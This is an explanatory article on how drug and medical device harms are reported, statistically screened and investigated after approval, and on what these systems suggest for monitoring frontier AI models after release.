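# Drug and Medical Device Safety Monitoring as a Model for Frontier AI

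## What is post-market surveillance, and why look to it for AI?

Post-market surveillance is the monitoring of a product's safety after it goes on sale. For drugs it is called pharmacovigilance, while makers of medical devices such as pacemakers, hip implants and insulin pumps use the general term. Companies and regulators collect reports of harm, search health records for patterns, and try to work out whether the product caused the harm. They then act on what they find, for example by adding a warning to the label, limiting who should take the drug, or removing the product from the market.

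An adverse event is any harmful occurrence after someone uses a product, whether or not the product caused it. If a man takes a hay fever tablet and breaks his leg on the stairs the next morning, that is an adverse event. It counts as an adverse reaction only if somebody suspects the tablet caused the fall, perhaps by making him drowsy. Much of the work in drug safety is finding out which events are reactions.

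Almost every effective drug causes some harmful reactions, so regulators judge its benefit-risk balance, meaning whether its benefits outweigh its harms for the intended users. Heart damage in a few patients out of a hundred may be tolerable in a drug for advanced cancer but would be unacceptable in a hay fever tablet. Regulators base their judgement at approval on the evidence available then, and it can change once large numbers of people use the drug.

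In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves drugs and devices and monitors them afterwards. In the European Union, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) evaluates most new drugs and shares the monitoring with member states' national agencies. Britain has its own agency, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA).

A company that wants to sell a new drug must test it in people and then persuade the regulator that it is safe and effective for a stated use. The requirements for devices increase with risk. Devices in the highest US class, Class III, generally need their own clinical evidence, while many moderate-risk devices reach the US market because they resemble one already on sale. In the EU, certification bodies outside the EMA do most of the device checks.

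### Why trials before approval miss harms

In the usual sequence of drug trials, researchers first check for basic toxicity in people without the disease (Phase I), then examine safety and efficacy in people who have it (Phases II and III), according to *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024). *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* reports that the FDA has traditionally wanted at least two adequate and well-controlled trials. But most pivotal trials, which the FDA relies on for approval, enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to the medical news service MDedge.

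The limit that comes from size is the easiest to quantify. If n people take a drug and none of them suffers a particular harm, the true rate of that harm may still be above zero. If each person independently has a risk p of the harm, the chance that all n escape it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives an estimate of how high the rate could be. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. Since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, p is about 3/n.

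This is the rule of three. If no events occur among n people, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the event rate is about 3/n. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to fellow surgeons, some of whom were claiming complication rates of zero for the new keyhole operations. They said it applies when n is above 30.

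Suppose 3,000 people receive a drug in a trial and none of them develops liver failure. The rule gives 3/3,000, so a true rate as high as 1 in 1,000 is still compatible with the result. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, the expected number of cases in the trial is 0.3, and the chance of seeing none is 0.9999 to the power 3,000, or about 74%. If a million people later took the drug, about 100 of them would develop liver failure.

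The company would have to give the drug to about 30,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case, and one case would prove little, since liver failure has other causes. The n in the formula counts only people who took the drug, so if half of the 3,000 received a placebo, the bound rises to 1 in 500.

A larger trial can detect rarer harms, but not harms that appear after it ends. If a drug causes harm only after two years of use, a six-month trial will not show it, however many patients it enrolls. The 3/n bound applies only to people like those in the trial who take the drug in the same way and for the same length of time.

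Those people are not typical. Researchers usually exclude patients with other serious illnesses and often exclude pregnant women, partly to protect them and partly because the drug's effect is easier to see in a uniform group. The way participants use the drug is not typical either. Trial staff fix the dose, ask about other medicines and examine the patients on a schedule. Outside the trial, people forget doses or double them and combine the drug with whatever other medicines they have at home, and doctors prescribe it for conditions for which it hasn't been studied.

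Regulators approve drugs on limited evidence and keep monitoring them afterwards. Requiring trials of 30,000 people over five years would cost so much that very few drugs would reach the market, and patients who might have benefited would have to wait. Over the last decade, the FDA has moved further towards approving drugs early and monitoring them later. *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* describes its growing use of faster routes to approval, which often rely on fewer and shorter trials, and cites research that links faster approval to more safety problems afterwards.

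### How the monitoring arose

Both premarket review and post-market surveillance of drugs grew out of disasters. In 1937 a US company sold Elixir Sulfanilamide, an antibacterial drug dissolved in a poisonous solvent, without testing its safety. More than 100 people died. Congress responded with the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which required manufacturers to supply evidence of safety before marketing a drug (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, 2025). The Act did not set up any regular way to learn what happened to patients once a drug was on the market.

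Thalidomide exposed that gap. Companies sold it as a sedative in many countries from the late 1950s, and pregnant women took it for nausea. Thousands of children were born with malformed limbs before doctors in Germany and Australia connected the cases with the drug in 1961. A small trial can miss this kind of harm. Researchers had not studied the drug in pregnant women, the harm was to the child rather than the patient, and it became visible only months after the dose. Nobody had the job of collecting such cases, and individual doctors noticed the pattern because the malformation was otherwise so rare that a handful of cases stood out.

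Governments then created that job. In the United States, the Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962 required companies to report adverse reactions to the FDA and, for the first time, to show that their drugs worked. Gailmard and colleagues note that early reporting was neither formal nor centralised.

In 1964, Britain started the Yellow Card scheme, in which doctors reported suspected drug reactions on a yellow form. The medicines regulator, the MHRA, runs it today with an expert commission. In 1968, the World Health Organization (WHO) began an international programme to pool national reports, since a reaction too rare to stand out in one country's reports may stand out when many countries' reports are combined. Its database, VigiBase, held over 40 million reports by early 2026, according to IntuitionLabs, a vendor in the field.

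Reporting matters partly because regulators can act on the results. Carpenter and Ezell explain that after approval, a regulator can order further trials, inspect factories, change the label or take the product off the market.

### How often problems emerge after approval

The best-known count of safety events after approval is *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017), published in the medical journal *JAMA*. It covers all 222 novel therapeutics that the FDA approved from 2001 through 2010, of which 183 were conventional pharmaceuticals and 39 were biologics (drugs made from living cells or organisms). It follows them to February 2017, a median of 11.7 years, and counts withdrawals for safety reasons, new or extended boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a US label), and FDA safety communications.

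They found 123 such events, affecting 71 of the 222 products (32%). An estimated 30.8% of products had an event within ten years of approval (95% confidence interval, 25.1% to 37.5%). The median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years, several times longer than the follow-up in a typical pivotal trial. Biologics had events at about twice the rate of other drugs.

Of the 123 events, 61 were boxed warnings and 59 were safety communications, both of which leave a drug on sale. Only 3 were withdrawals, so the study does not show that a third of approvals went wrong. The study also records FDA actions, not harm to patients. It leaves out harms that nobody noticed and harms that the FDA handled by adding a line to the ordinary warnings section of the label.

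The share of drugs with a later safety action depends heavily on which actions are counted. The newer *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* reports a higher figure. It covers 52 cancer drugs that came through one of the faster routes between 2011 and 2020, and 36 of them (69%) had a later safety action. But 33 of the drugs had new entries under warnings and precautions, which Downing and colleagues did not count. The remaining categories (6 drugs with boxed warnings, 4 with safety communications, 2 withdrawn) cover at most 12 drugs, or 23%. That is below the 2017 figure, though these drugs had also spent less time on the market.

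An older *JAMA* study, summarised in *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, counted only new boxed warnings and withdrawals. It estimated a 20% chance that a new drug would receive such a warning or be withdrawn over 25 years. Half of the new warnings came within seven years of a drug's introduction. It is fair to expect a serious change of view on between a fifth and a third of new drugs, and the change may take years.

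### Frontier AI, and why researchers made the comparison

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Each model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a developer adjusts by training the model on enormous amounts of text and other data. The same model can draft a contract, write software, tutor a child, sort job applications or answer a question about chest pain. Unlike a drug, which is approved for specific uses even if doctors also prescribe it for others, a general-purpose model has no list of approved uses, and its developer learns many of its uses only after release.

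Most people use these models through a service that runs on the computers of the developer or a cloud company. Often they reach the model through a second company's product. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) gives the example of Duolingo Max, a language-learning product that used OpenAI's GPT-4. Whoever runs the service receives users' requests and can replace the model for all users at once.

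Other developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can copy and run these open-weight models. Cloud companies that host them still receive usage data, but when people run them on their own machines, usage data is very hard to gather at scale. Models also change more than drugs do. A drug's molecule stays the same for as long as it is sold, while AI developers often release new versions, sometimes under the same product name, so a report of harm from the spring may concern a model that nobody was using by the autumn.

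In most places, AI developers don't need a regulator's approval before releasing a model. They do test their models, and the rule of three applies to those tests too. If 3,000 test conversations produce no dangerous answer, the result is still compatible with a rate of up to 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a service with ten million conversations a day would give 10,000 dangerous answers daily. Test conversations cost far less than enrolling patients in a trial, so a developer can run a very large number of them. But it cannot easily make them resemble real users' conversations, and the bound holds only to the extent that they do.

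Early calls for an "FDA for AI" mostly concerned approval before release, and Carpenter and Ezell doubt that this kind of approval suits a product so hard to define. The case for borrowing the FDA's monitoring is partly separate, and starts from the fact that testing before release cannot fully predict what a model will do in use. In *Safe before sale* (2023), which drew on interviews with 20 experts, the Ada Lovelace Institute judged models like GPT-4 to be at least as complex as Class III devices and more novel, with risks potentially as severe. Drug regulators have decades of experience with products whose harms appear only in wide use. Gailmard and colleagues add that the FDA's reporting systems can pick up a risk that nobody specified beforehand, which is useful when a technology's failures are still hard to list. Regulators also lack information about AI in use. General-purpose AI has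 reached billions of users, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), yet the duties to report incidents remain narrow and differ between jurisdictions. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI points out that the companies selling the models hold most of what is known about how they perform after release.

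## How are harms from drugs and devices reported?

Drug companies, like AI developers, often hear about problems with their products before anyone in government does. The law requires drug companies to report these problems to the regulator within fixed deadlines. Doctors and patients can also report problems, to the company or directly to the regulator, but in the United States and Britain they don't have to. An unsolicited report of this kind is called a spontaneous report.

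### From a symptom to a database

Suppose a woman of 62 starts a new blood pressure tablet, and ten days later her skin and eyes turn yellow. Her doctor stops the tablet, sends her to hospital and tells the company that makes the drug. By international convention, a report is valid once it includes an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspected product and an adverse event. An age, a sex or a set of initials is enough to make someone identifiable, even without a name, because it shows that a real person exists. If the doctor had said only that "some patients" turned yellow, the company would have had to ask for details.

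Someone at the company then enters the case in a standard electronic format and codes it. One doctor may write "went yellow" and another "icterus". The coder gives both the same term, jaundice, from the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities (MedDRA). The FDA, the EMA and the WHO programme all use this dictionary, so a search for jaundice finds both cases.

The next step is to decide whether the event was serious. An event is serious if it kills the patient or threatens their life, puts them in hospital or keeps them there longer, causes lasting disability or a birth defect, or is medically important in some other way. The woman's jaundice is serious because she went to hospital. Seriousness is different from severity, so a severe headache that passes by the evening usually isn't serious.

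The hospital pharmacist and the woman herself may also report the case, which would leave the regulator with three records of one illness. Staff and software look for duplicates by comparing ages, dates, drugs and events, but these details are often missing. *Early Evaluation of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Adverse Event Monitoring* (Lakhan, 2026) found that 38.5% of the FDA's drug reports lacked the patient's age and 12.4% lacked the patient's sex. Updates also need to be linked to the original report, since the company must send a follow-up if it later learns that the woman had gallstones.

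That detail would matter for causality assessment, the judgement of whether the drug caused the event. An assessor asks whether the jaundice began after the first tablet, whether another illness or medicine could explain it, and whether it cleared when she stopped. If she took the drug again and the jaundice returned, the case would be much stronger, though doctors rarely restart a drug to test this. The WHO programme's scale runs from "certain" through "probable" and "possible" to "unlikely".

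In both the US and the EU, a company must submit a spontaneous report even if its own doctors think the drug didn't cause the harm. Otherwise, it could keep damaging cases out of the database by disputing the cause. As a result, the databases include many harms that the drugs didn't cause.

### Who must report, and how quickly

| Who reports | What they must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Drug companies, US | Serious reactions not already on the label | 15 days |
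| Drug companies, EU | All serious reactions; non-serious reactions that occur in Europe | 15 days; 90 days |
| Device makers, US | Deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again | 30 days, or 5 working days if urgent action is needed to prevent substantial harm |
| Hospitals and similar facilities, US | Device-related deaths (to the FDA and the maker) and serious injuries (to the maker) | 10 working days |
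| Device makers, EU | Serious incidents | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a serious public health threat |
| Clinicians and patients, US and UK | Whatever they suspect | None (voluntary) |

A report of the woman's jaundice would go to the EU's database within 15 days whether or not the label mentioned jaundice. In the US, the 15-day rule would apply only if the label did not mention it. Otherwise, the company could wait and include the case in its next periodic report. The US rule makes new problems easier to see among the urgent reports, but it could delay the discovery that a known reaction has become more frequent or more dangerous.

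Device makers must report some malfunctions that hurt nobody. If an insulin pump delivers the wrong dose and a nurse notices in time, the maker still has to tell the FDA, because the same malfunction could harm the next patient. Drug reporting has no close equivalent for near misses, although regulators accept reports of medication errors.

The deadline for a European drug report is counted from the day the company receives the latest information, which is day 0, according to the European Medicines Agency's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026). Since December 2025, the agency has automatically sent companies notices showing whether they meet the deadlines.

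Companies often miss reporting deadlines. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* describes a study in which US researchers checked 4.4 million reports that device makers sent to the FDA between September 2019 and December 2022. Of these, 71% arrived within 30 days and 9% took more than six months. The press release gives the number of late reports as over 1.2 million, but 685,094 of these had missing or invalid dates, so nobody can tell whether they were late. About 600,000 definitely were. Three manufacturers accounted for more than half of the late reports, and makers of high-risk devices were late more often than makers of low-risk ones. Summary reports, which bundle many events together, were late more often, with 55% missing the deadline according to HealthDay's *Medical Device Adverse Event Reports Often Incomplete, Inaccurate*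 (2026).

### The main databases

| Database | Who runs it, and what it covers | Size | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAERS | FDA; drugs and biologics | 26.3 million reports (end of 2025) or 32.8 million (March 2026), depending on the count | Searchable dashboard |
| EudraVigilance | EMA; medicines authorised in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) | 31.3 million reports on 17.9 million cases (end of 2025) | Summaries and limited case details, by substance |
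| VigiBase | Uppsala Monitoring Centre, for the WHO; medicines and vaccines | 42.4 million reports (end of 2025) | Summary counts |
| Yellow Card | MHRA; medicines, vaccines and devices | Over a million reports since 1964 | Summaries, by substance |
| MAUDE | FDA; devices | 14.4 million reports in 2020–2025 alone | Searchable, now moving to a new platform |

These figures can't be added up to give a world total because the databases overlap. *Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems* (Panajotovikj and Mestres, 2026) found that VigiBase and FAERS shared about 11.1 million reports. The VigiBase figure and the lower FAERS count both come from that paper. The higher FAERS count is Lakhan's, from the FDA's public dashboard. The difference of 6.5 million is far too large to be ten weeks of new reports, but part of it may be duplicates, which Lakhan did not remove. EudraVigilance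 has more reports than cases because one case can have an initial report and several follow-ups.

In March 2026, the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), a single platform meant to replace seven databases, including FAERS and MAUDE. Together, those databases received about 6 million reports a year and cost about $37 million a year to run. The FDA published drug reports quarterly until it announced faster publication in 2025, and AEMS is meant to publish reports on all the products the FDA regulates in close to real time. The FDA planned to move the device reports to AEMS by the end of May 2026, and Chen (2026) says in *FDA Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS)*, a guide for device makers, that it has done so.

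*Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, notes that AEMS shows device reports going back to 1986, whereas the public could search only the last ten years in MAUDE. It also notes that companies' reporting duties are unchanged. The new platform therefore lets outsiders see reports sooner and search them more easily, but it doesn't by itself capture unreported harms. Outsiders can also see reports before anyone has assessed them. Peter Pitts, a former FDA official cited by Chen, objects to turning raw reports into a crowdsourcing exercise. Users must click through a warning about the data before they can search.

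### How many harms go unreported

The usual estimate is that about 94% of adverse drug reactions are never reported. It comes from a 2006 review by Hazell and Shakir of 37 studies from 12 countries. Researchers in those studies looked for adverse reactions in hospitals and general practices and calculated what percentage of those they found had never been reported. *Optimizing classification of diseases through language model analysis of symptoms*, which summarises the review, reports that the studies yielded 43 estimates, with a median of 94% and an interquartile range of 82% to 98%.

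Estimates of under-reporting vary too widely for the median to be a reliable way to correct the counts. At the median, 6% of reactions reach the database, so each report represents about 17 reactions. At the lower quartile, 82% under-reporting, each report represents between five and six reactions, and at the upper quartile, 98%, it represents 50. A quarter of the estimates fall below 82% and a quarter above 98%. Multiplying the number of reports by 17 could easily give a total that is wrong by a factor of three in either direction.

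The median also combines trivial and serious reactions. The regulator loses little information when a doctor doesn't report a mild rash from penicillin. In the general practice studies, under-reporting was lower for serious reactions, but in studies of particular serious reactions to particular drugs, the median was still high, at 85%.

Some of the worst reactions go unreported too. In toxic epidermal necrolysis, large areas of skin die and peel away, and many patients die. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study that identified 674 cases over six years. The national programme had received reports of 4% of them. The review also cites an Australian hospital where 71.6% of patients with severe skin reactions had a report on file. The studies differ in other ways besides country, but the contrast suggests that low reporting isn't inevitable and that it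 depends a good deal on a hospital's practices.

Bill Inman, the doctor who ran the Yellow Card scheme in its early years, blamed under-reporting on doctors' attitudes. Among other things, he thought they assumed that only safe drugs reached the market, feared lawsuits, and hesitated to report a mere suspicion. Doctors are more likely to report a reaction that is serious, involves a new drug, or isn't mentioned on the label, and these are the reports regulators most need. People are much less likely to suspect a drug when the reaction takes years to develop or looks like an ordinary illness of old age.

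### Do patients' reports add anything?

The share of reports that come from patients varies widely between countries. Lakhan found that consumers and others outside the health professions had sent 48% of the reports in the FDA's drug database. The EMA puts the patient share at about 6% for 2025, but it calculates this by dividing reports from European patients by reports from the whole world. European patients sent about 18% of the reports from within the European Economic Area. The number of reports they sent fell by 11% from 2024.

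Patients know when they took a drug, what else they took without telling their doctor, and how they felt afterwards. But they can't usually supply a diagnosis or test results, and they may blame the drug for whatever happened next. Avery and colleagues compared patients' and clinicians' Yellow Cards in an evaluation published in 2011. Patients listed more suspected reactions per report and more often described how the reactions had affected their lives. Combining the two sets of reports produced more potential signals than clinicians' reports alone, although a few signals disappeared in the combined set. On this evidence, patients' reports add information, but somebody has to follow them up to get the medical details.

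### Why counts can't rank products

The number of reports about a harm depends on three quantities that the database doesn't contain. Leaving coincidences aside,

reports = number of users × rate of harm × share of harms reported.

Comparing the risks of two drugs from reports of harm requires knowing how many people took each drug and what share of the harms was reported. Suppose drug A has 500 reports of liver failure and drug B has 50. If 5 million people took A and 100,000 took B, then A has one report per 10,000 users and B has one per 2,000, so B looks five times worse. But if doctors reported 5% of the cases with A and 50% of those with B, the true rate is 1 in 500 for A and 1 in 1,000 for B, so A is twice as risky. A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can count its users and conversations, which drug regulators can't do for drugs, but it would still have to estimate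 how many harms nobody reported.

The FDA therefore warns that its reports can't be used to estimate how often an event occurs. In Lakhan's figures, Humira, an injection for arthritis and other immune diseases, had 662,612 reports and aspirin had 492,061, but these numbers also reflect how widely doctors prescribe a drug, how long it has been on sale and how its maker collects reports. Makers' reporting habits can distort a whole database. MedDeviceGuide, the industry website that supplied the MAUDE total above, found that glucose monitors and insulin pumps accounted for more than half of all device reports, mainly because a few manufacturers report in very large volumes.

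Publicity affects the last term of the formula. After a news story, a regulator's warning or a lawsuit, people report events they would otherwise have ignored, including old ones, which is called stimulated reporting. The heartburn drug Zantac had 356,186 reports in Lakhan's analysis. The FDA asked companies to take it off the US market in 2020 because of a contaminant, and thousands of people then sued, so the lawsuits probably account for many of the reports. Reports may therefore increase after a warning only because people heard about it.

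These explanations are hard to separate in the case of TruDi, a system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. According to Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), the FDA received eight reports about it in the roughly three years before the maker added AI to its software in 2021, and has received at least 100 since. The AI may have made the device less accurate, or surgeons may have used it in many more operations or become more willing to report problems once it was advertised as AI. The current owner says there is no credible evidence that the device or its AI caused the injuries. The reports can't show which explanation is right, but an increase of that size is a good reason to find out how many operations there were and to examine the individual cases.

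### What reporting does well

Reporting works best for harms that are striking and otherwise very rare, like those of thalidomide. Toxic epidermal necrolysis, for example, affects perhaps one or two people per million each year. Suppose a million people take a new drug for a year and it causes the disease in 1 in 20,000 of them, or 50 people. Even if doctors report only 4% of cases, as in Canada, the regulator receives two reports. Without the drug, it would expect fewer than 0.1 reports, so two are enough to start an investigation.

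Now suppose the drug causes heart attacks instead, and 5,000 of the million users would have had one anyway. The drug adds another 1,000, twenty times as many victims as in the first example. But each doctor sees a heart attack in a patient who might well have had one without the drug, so the doctor has little reason to report it.

A more common illness can stand out in reports if it begins soon after treatment. In 1998, the FDA licensed RotaShield, the first US vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants. By July 1999, the US vaccine reporting system had received 15 reports of infants with intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into another and blocks it. Twelve of the 15 had fallen ill within a week of a dose. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention told doctors to stop giving the vaccine while it investigated. Further studies confirmed the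 link, and the manufacturer withdrew RotaShield that October. The trials before approval had found a few cases among more than 10,000 vaccinated infants, too few to rule out chance.

The EMA cites a more recent case from 2025, when its safety committee investigated reports of older people who needed hospital treatment after a live vaccine against chikungunya, a viral disease spread by mosquitoes. EudraVigilance reports were central to that assessment, which led to a formal EU review of the vaccine. Hospital stays are common at that age, so the reports alone could not show how many of those stays the vaccine had caused.

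## How is a safety signal found in the data?

In 2025, EudraVigilance received nearly 1.8 million reports of suspected reactions to medicines on sale, about 5,000 a day, according to the European Medicines Agency. Nobody can study that many one by one, so regulators use software to find combinations of drug and event that appear more often than expected. Staff then read the reports of those combinations and judge whether there is a signal. A signal is information that suggests a new or changed link between a product and a harm and is strong enough to investigate.

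### Comparing reports with reports

Without a count of each drug's users, the software can only check whether a harm makes up a larger share of one drug's reports than of other drugs' reports, which statisticians call disproportionality. Suppose a database holds 1,000 reports on drug A and 100,000 on all other drugs:

| | Liver failure | Other events | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 30 (a) | 970 (b) | 1,000 |
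| All other drugs | 500 (c) | 99,500 (d) | 100,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides drug A's share of liver failure reports by the share for the other drugs:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] ÷ [c / (c + d)] = 0.03 ÷ 0.005 = 6.0

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) uses odds instead of shares, so it divides the reports that mention the event by the reports that don't:

ROR = (a / b) ÷ (c / d) = (30 / 970) ÷ (500 / 99,500) ≈ 6.2

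The two ratios are close whenever the event makes up a small part of the reports.

The information component (IC), which the WHO programme uses, starts from the number of reports that would mention both the drug and the event if the two were unrelated. Of all 101,000 reports, 530 mention liver failure, so 1,000 reports picked at random would include about 5.25 that do. This is the expected count, E, and the observed count, O, is 30. The formula, as given in R Documentation's *Information component*, a manual page for statistical software, is:

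IC = log₂[(O + 0.5) / (E + 0.5)] = log₂(30.5 / 5.75) ≈ 2.4

An IC of 0 means the database holds as many reports as expected. Each extra point doubles the number, so an IC of 2.4 means about 5.3 times as many reports as expected.

A PRR of 6 doesn't mean that drug A makes liver failure six times as likely. If patients sent in another 500 reports of mild rashes after taking drug A, liver failure would make up only 2% of its reports and the PRR would fall to 4, although the drug would be no safer for the liver.

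### Small counts and thresholds

A database with thousands of drugs and thousands of event terms has millions of possible drug-event pairs, and most have an expected count far below one. If the expected count is 0.01, a single coincidental report is 100 times the expected number. Adding 0.5 to both the observed and expected counts lowers this ratio to 1.5/0.51, or about 2.9. Statisticians call this shrinkage because it pulls the ratio towards 1. It hardly affects drug A, whose ratio falls only from 5.7 to 5.3.

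The method is Bayesian and starts from a weak assumption that the drug and event are unrelated, which a handful of reports can outweigh. With the usual 95% interval around the IC, one or two reports can never raise the lower end above zero, however small the expected count. Norén, Hopstadius and Bate (2011) argue in *Shrinkage observed-to-expected ratios for robust and transparent large-scale pattern discovery* that significance tests alone don't suit this kind of search, because they don't measure the size of a deviation separately.

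Because real reactions also begin with a single report, shrinkage can hide them at first. EMA staff therefore look at reports of some events that are rare but often caused by drugs, such as toxic epidermal necrolysis, even when the statistics are unremarkable.

A common rule is to raise an alert when there are at least three reports and the lower end of the PRR's 95% confidence interval is above 1. The European Medicines Agency used this rule in a study to validate its screening. Drug A would easily trigger an alert, with an interval of about 4.2 to 8.6. Another common rule requires three reports, a PRR of at least 2 and a chi-square statistic of at least 4.

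Some researchers require a pair to pass several tests at once. *Pharmacovigilance study on old drugs repurposed for rare diseases across different indications* uses four. But according to the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017), the choice of statistic matters much less than the thresholds. The agency advises against requiring a lower bound well above 1, because that could hide reactions that a drug makes only modestly more likely. If staff have too many false alerts, it is better to require more reports. The share of alerts that turn out to be real also falls as a drug gets older, so the agency suggests varying the thresholds over a drug's life.

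In an EMA study described in PharmTech's *EMA Database Aids Safety Monitoring*, statistical screening could have detected about 54% of important reactions earlier than routine monitoring did. It would not have detected the rest any earlier, which is a good reason for clinicians to keep reading individual cases.

### False alerts and missed ones

Reports about another drug can hide a signal, an effect called masking. Suppose the database also contains 10,000 reports on drug B, and 3,000 of them mention liver failure. The share of comparator reports that mention liver failure rises from 0.5% to about 3.2%, so drug A's PRR drops from 6 to 0.94 and the alert disappears. A lawsuit could easily produce that many reports, as probably happened with Zantac. Analysts can leave drug B out and recalculate, but they will only do so if they suspect masking.

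Confounding by indication produces false alerts when the disease a drug treats causes the reported event. Suppose doctors prescribe drug A for hepatitis, an inflammation of the liver that can cause liver failure. The disease, rather than the drug, might then have caused the liver failure in the 30 reports. Comparing drug A with other hepatitis drugs can check this. If liver failure makes up 3% of their reports too, the PRR is 1. More generally, the European Medicines Agency found that analysing subgroups of reports separately improved the detection of real reactions and the share of alerts that were real, at least in large international databases. Age and region were the most promising ways to divide the reports.

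Duplicates create false alerts too. The case of the woman with jaundice, which reached the regulator three times, would meet the three-report minimum on its own. Researchers who use the FDA's data usually follow its recommendation to keep only the latest report under each case number, as *A Comprehensive Disproportionality Analysis of Drug‐Related Head Injury Reports* describes. This removes old versions of a report, but it misses duplicates when two people report the same patient's illness and their reports have different case numbers.

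*Pharmacoepidemiology in chronic diseases*, an editorial from October 2026, recommends repeating an analysis in another country's database to separate a drug's effects from reporting habits. All nine database studies it reviews used the FDA's data, and only one also used a second database. VigiBase contains many of the same reports as the FDA's database, so repeating an analysis there is weaker confirmation than repeating it in a database with separate reports.

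### From an alert to a decision

In the EU, staff at the EMA or a national agency first validate an alert. They check whether the product information already lists the reaction, whether the cases are well documented, and whether the timing is consistent with the drug causing the reaction. An expert responsible for that drug then confirms the signal and passes it to the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC), the EMA's safety committee. PRAC sets its priority, mainly by how serious the harm is and how many people it could affect. It then assesses the evidence, often after asking the company for more data. It may decide to keep watching, ask for a study, change the product information, or begin a wider review that can end in a restriction or withdrawal.

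Few alerts reach PRAC. In 2025, the European Medicines Agency's own team reviewed 1,201 potential signals in detail. PRAC assessed 60 confirmed signals that year, 33 from the agency's team and 27 from member states. That is about one confirmed signal for every 36 potential signals the team reviewed, although some reviews will have run from one year into the next. About 85% of the 60 relied partly on EudraVigilance data. Japan's National Institute of Health Sciences (NIHS) reports that PRAC assessed 71 signals in 2024, of which 32 led to changes in the product information and 14 led only to routine monitoring.

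The FDA publishes a list of the potential signals it is investigating. It listed 603 from its drug reports between 2008 and 2019, according to *Characterization and corroboration of safety signals* (2022), a study in the *BMJ*. By December 2021 the agency had resolved 413 of them, and 322 of those (78%) led to some action, nearly always a change to the label.

The 78% figure doesn't show how many alerts are real, because FDA staff had already discarded weaker alerts before publishing the list, and adding a line to a label doesn't prove that the drug causes the harm. The researchers looked for outside evidence on the signals from 2014 and 2015. They found relevant published research for 57 of the resolved signals, and at least one study supported the FDA's action in only 17 of those cases. The researchers suggest that the FDA may have evidence it doesn't publish, or that it should investigate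 more thoroughly.

Alerts that academics publish have a worse record. *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021* (Loke, Mattishent and Navaneetharaja, 2024) followed up 56 supposedly new reactions to 24 drugs and found no study that confirmed any of them. One was miscarriage after antiviral drugs, and a later study found no link between those drugs and adverse birth outcomes. Hardly anyone had checked the rest, so they may be real or false. Part of the problem is that the FDA's data are free and an online calculator gives a PRR in seconds, so a researcher can try hundreds of drug-reaction pairs and publish the ones that stand out.

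Two studies that compared disproportionality with better evidence reached different conclusions. One examined 15 reactions on which European regulators had already acted and found that reactions with higher ratios also tended to have higher risks in observational studies. The other examined 125 adverse effects of randomly chosen drugs and found only a weak correlation between the ratios and the results of systematic reviews. Loke and colleagues point out that choosing well-established reactions may have biased the first study towards finding agreement. A regulator assessing a new alert doesn't know whether the reaction is real, so the study of randomly chosen drugs is the better guide to how far the regulator can trust the ratio.

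### Active surveillance

Active surveillance means searching health records or insurance claims for harms instead of waiting for reports. These records include people who took a drug and were not harmed, so researchers can calculate rates. In 2007, Congress told the FDA to build such a system. The painkiller Vioxx had left the market three years earlier, and some researchers have argued that insurance data would have exposed its heart risks sooner.

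The FDA's system is called Sentinel. Insurers and health systems keep their own patient records but convert them to a common format. A coordinating centre sends each of them the same program, which they run on their own computers. They return only totals, such as the number of new users of a drug and how many of them had a stroke, and the centre combines these. This method, called a distributed query, lets the FDA use millions of records without putting them in one place. The EMA set up a similar network, DARWIN EU, in 2022, with a coordinating centre in Rotterdam.

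The blood thinner Pradaxa shows why regulators need to know the rate of a side effect as well as the number of reports. After approving Pradaxa in 2010, the FDA received far more reports of serious bleeding for it than for warfarin, the old drug it was meant to replace. But doctors already knew that warfarin caused bleeding, and few bothered to report it. In 2012, the FDA used Sentinel's pilot version to count bleeds among new users of each drug and found that the rate was no higher on Pradaxa. Two years later, a larger FDA study of older patients adjusted more fully for differences between the two groups. It found fewer strokes and brain bleeds on Pradaxa but more bleeding in the stomach and gut, a risk the 2012 analysis had missed.

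A self-controlled design compares each patient with themselves at another time, so differences between patients matter less. Researchers used this design in Sentinel to study RotaTeq, a successor to the RotaShield vaccine. Among infants who had developed a blocked bowel after vaccination, they compared the number of cases in the three weeks after a dose with the number in the following three weeks. An infant's sex, genes and family background are the same in both periods, so they can't explain a difference. The researchers did have to adjust for age, because the condition becomes more common over the first months of life.

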